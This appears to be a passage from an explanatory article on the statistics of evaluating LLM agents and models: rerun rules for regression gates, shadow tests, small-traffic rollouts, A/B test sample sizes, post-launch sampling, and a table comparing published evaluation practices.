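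Rerunning failed items prevents most false alarms. If the gate reruns each failed item twice and blocks the release only when the item fails at least once more, false alarms drop to about 2% of runs. The gate still catches any item that the new version always fails, but it catches an item whose solve rate has fallen from 99% to 50% only about 38% of the time, instead of 50%.

Basedash applies its strict rule to only five questions, which every model had answered perfectly on every trial. Any score below 100% on one of them triggers an alarm, regardless of the average score. Each question gets three trials, so an unchanged agent with a 99% chance of passing each of the 15 trials would set off a false alarm 14% of the time.

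Conversely, a test that used to fail can pass by chance. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* suggests a loop in which a language model edits its own instructions until a failing test passes, while the remaining tests check for new faults. If the agent already solves the failing task 30% of the time, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten useless edits, tested once each, will pass. Requiring five passes in a row lowers the chance of accepting any of them to about 2%. A single pass is much stronger evidence on a task the agent has never solved in many attempts.

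### After offline promotion

Offline tests cover only the items the team collected. *LLM Evaluation & Benchmarking*, a newsletter for product managers, recommends running simple rule-based checks on every code change and an LLM judge on held-out items before every release. It then recommends a shadow test, in which the new model runs alongside the old one on live requests but users see only the old model's answers, followed by an A/B test.

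A shadow test solves the problem of unrepresentative items. Because both systems receive the same requests, the team can analyse the results as a paired comparison. The test doesn't supply correct answers, so people or an LLM judge still have to grade the outputs. It also doesn't show how users would have reacted to the new system's outputs. An agent that sends emails or changes records needs a safe copy of the email or record system to act on during the test.

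A team can then give the candidate a small share of real traffic, which mainly protects against serious faults. Suppose a product handles 10,000 requests a day, 1% of requests normally end in an error, and the candidate receives 5% of the traffic. A sound candidate would produce about five errors a day. If the team stops the rollout when there are 11 or more errors in a day, it has about a 1% chance of stopping a sound candidate on a given day and an 88% chance of stopping one whose error rate has tripled. This check would not detect a 2-point drop in answer quality.

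Anthropic recommends A/B tests for significant changes once a product has enough traffic, and notes that they can take days or weeks. These tests measure what users do, such as whether they finish a task or come back. But each user sees only one version, so the comparison isn't paired. Detecting a rise in task completion from 70% to 72% takes about 8,200 users per version, roughly twice the number of items a paired offline comparison needs at 20% discordance. GrowthBook, which sells A/B testing software, points out that the noise comes from differences between users and from the randomness of the model's answers.

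Online tests have the same selection effects as offline ones. With 2,000 users per version, a test has about a 28% chance of detecting that 2-point rise, and the significant results will average about 3.7 points. A company that launches only the significant winners and adds up their measured gains will report almost twice the actual improvement. It can check the total by keeping a small group of users on the old version for a while after the launches.

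*AI Evals* recommends grading a sample of live sessions after launch and investigating if the lower end of the confidence interval falls below the team's threshold. This rule is cautious. If 188 of 200 sessions pass, the measured rate is 94%, but the Wilson interval starts at 89.8%, so a team with a threshold of 90% would investigate. That is reasonable because investigating takes little effort, but a team that automatically withdrew the product on the same signal would often do so needlessly.

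### Published practices compared

The organisations in this table chose to write about their evaluations, so they may not be typical. The last column gives the smallest true gain that each practice would detect 80% of the time. Basedash's figure comes from its own account. The other estimates assume independent items, a paired analysis and 20% discordance. With only 20 or 30 items, no gain would be detectable at that discordance, so the estimates for those sets assume instead that the candidate fails no item the baseline passes.

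| Practice | Items | Threshold | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tasks for a new agent | 20–50 | A clear, noticeable effect | 37 to 18 points |
| Rao and Jaggi, focused ablation | 30–50 | Coarse comparison only | 25 to 18 points |
| HolmesGPT, weekly regression run | 70, run once | Not stated; meant to catch breaking changes | 15 points |
| HolmesGPT, model comparison | Probably 20, run five times | Not stated | 18 points |
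| *AI Evals*, set for repeated use | Often 100 or more | Depends on the failure being checked | 12.5 points at 100 items |
| Rao and Jaggi, comparison that supports a claim | 100 or more | Paired estimate with an interval | 12.5 points at 100 items |
| Basedash, model and prompt changes | Not published | 95% interval excludes zero | About 10 points |
| GitHub, leak detection | Not published | Recall within a preset range, then an online test | Unknown |
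| GitHub's Copilot Chat, as summarised by ZenML | More than 1,000 | Not stated | 4 points |
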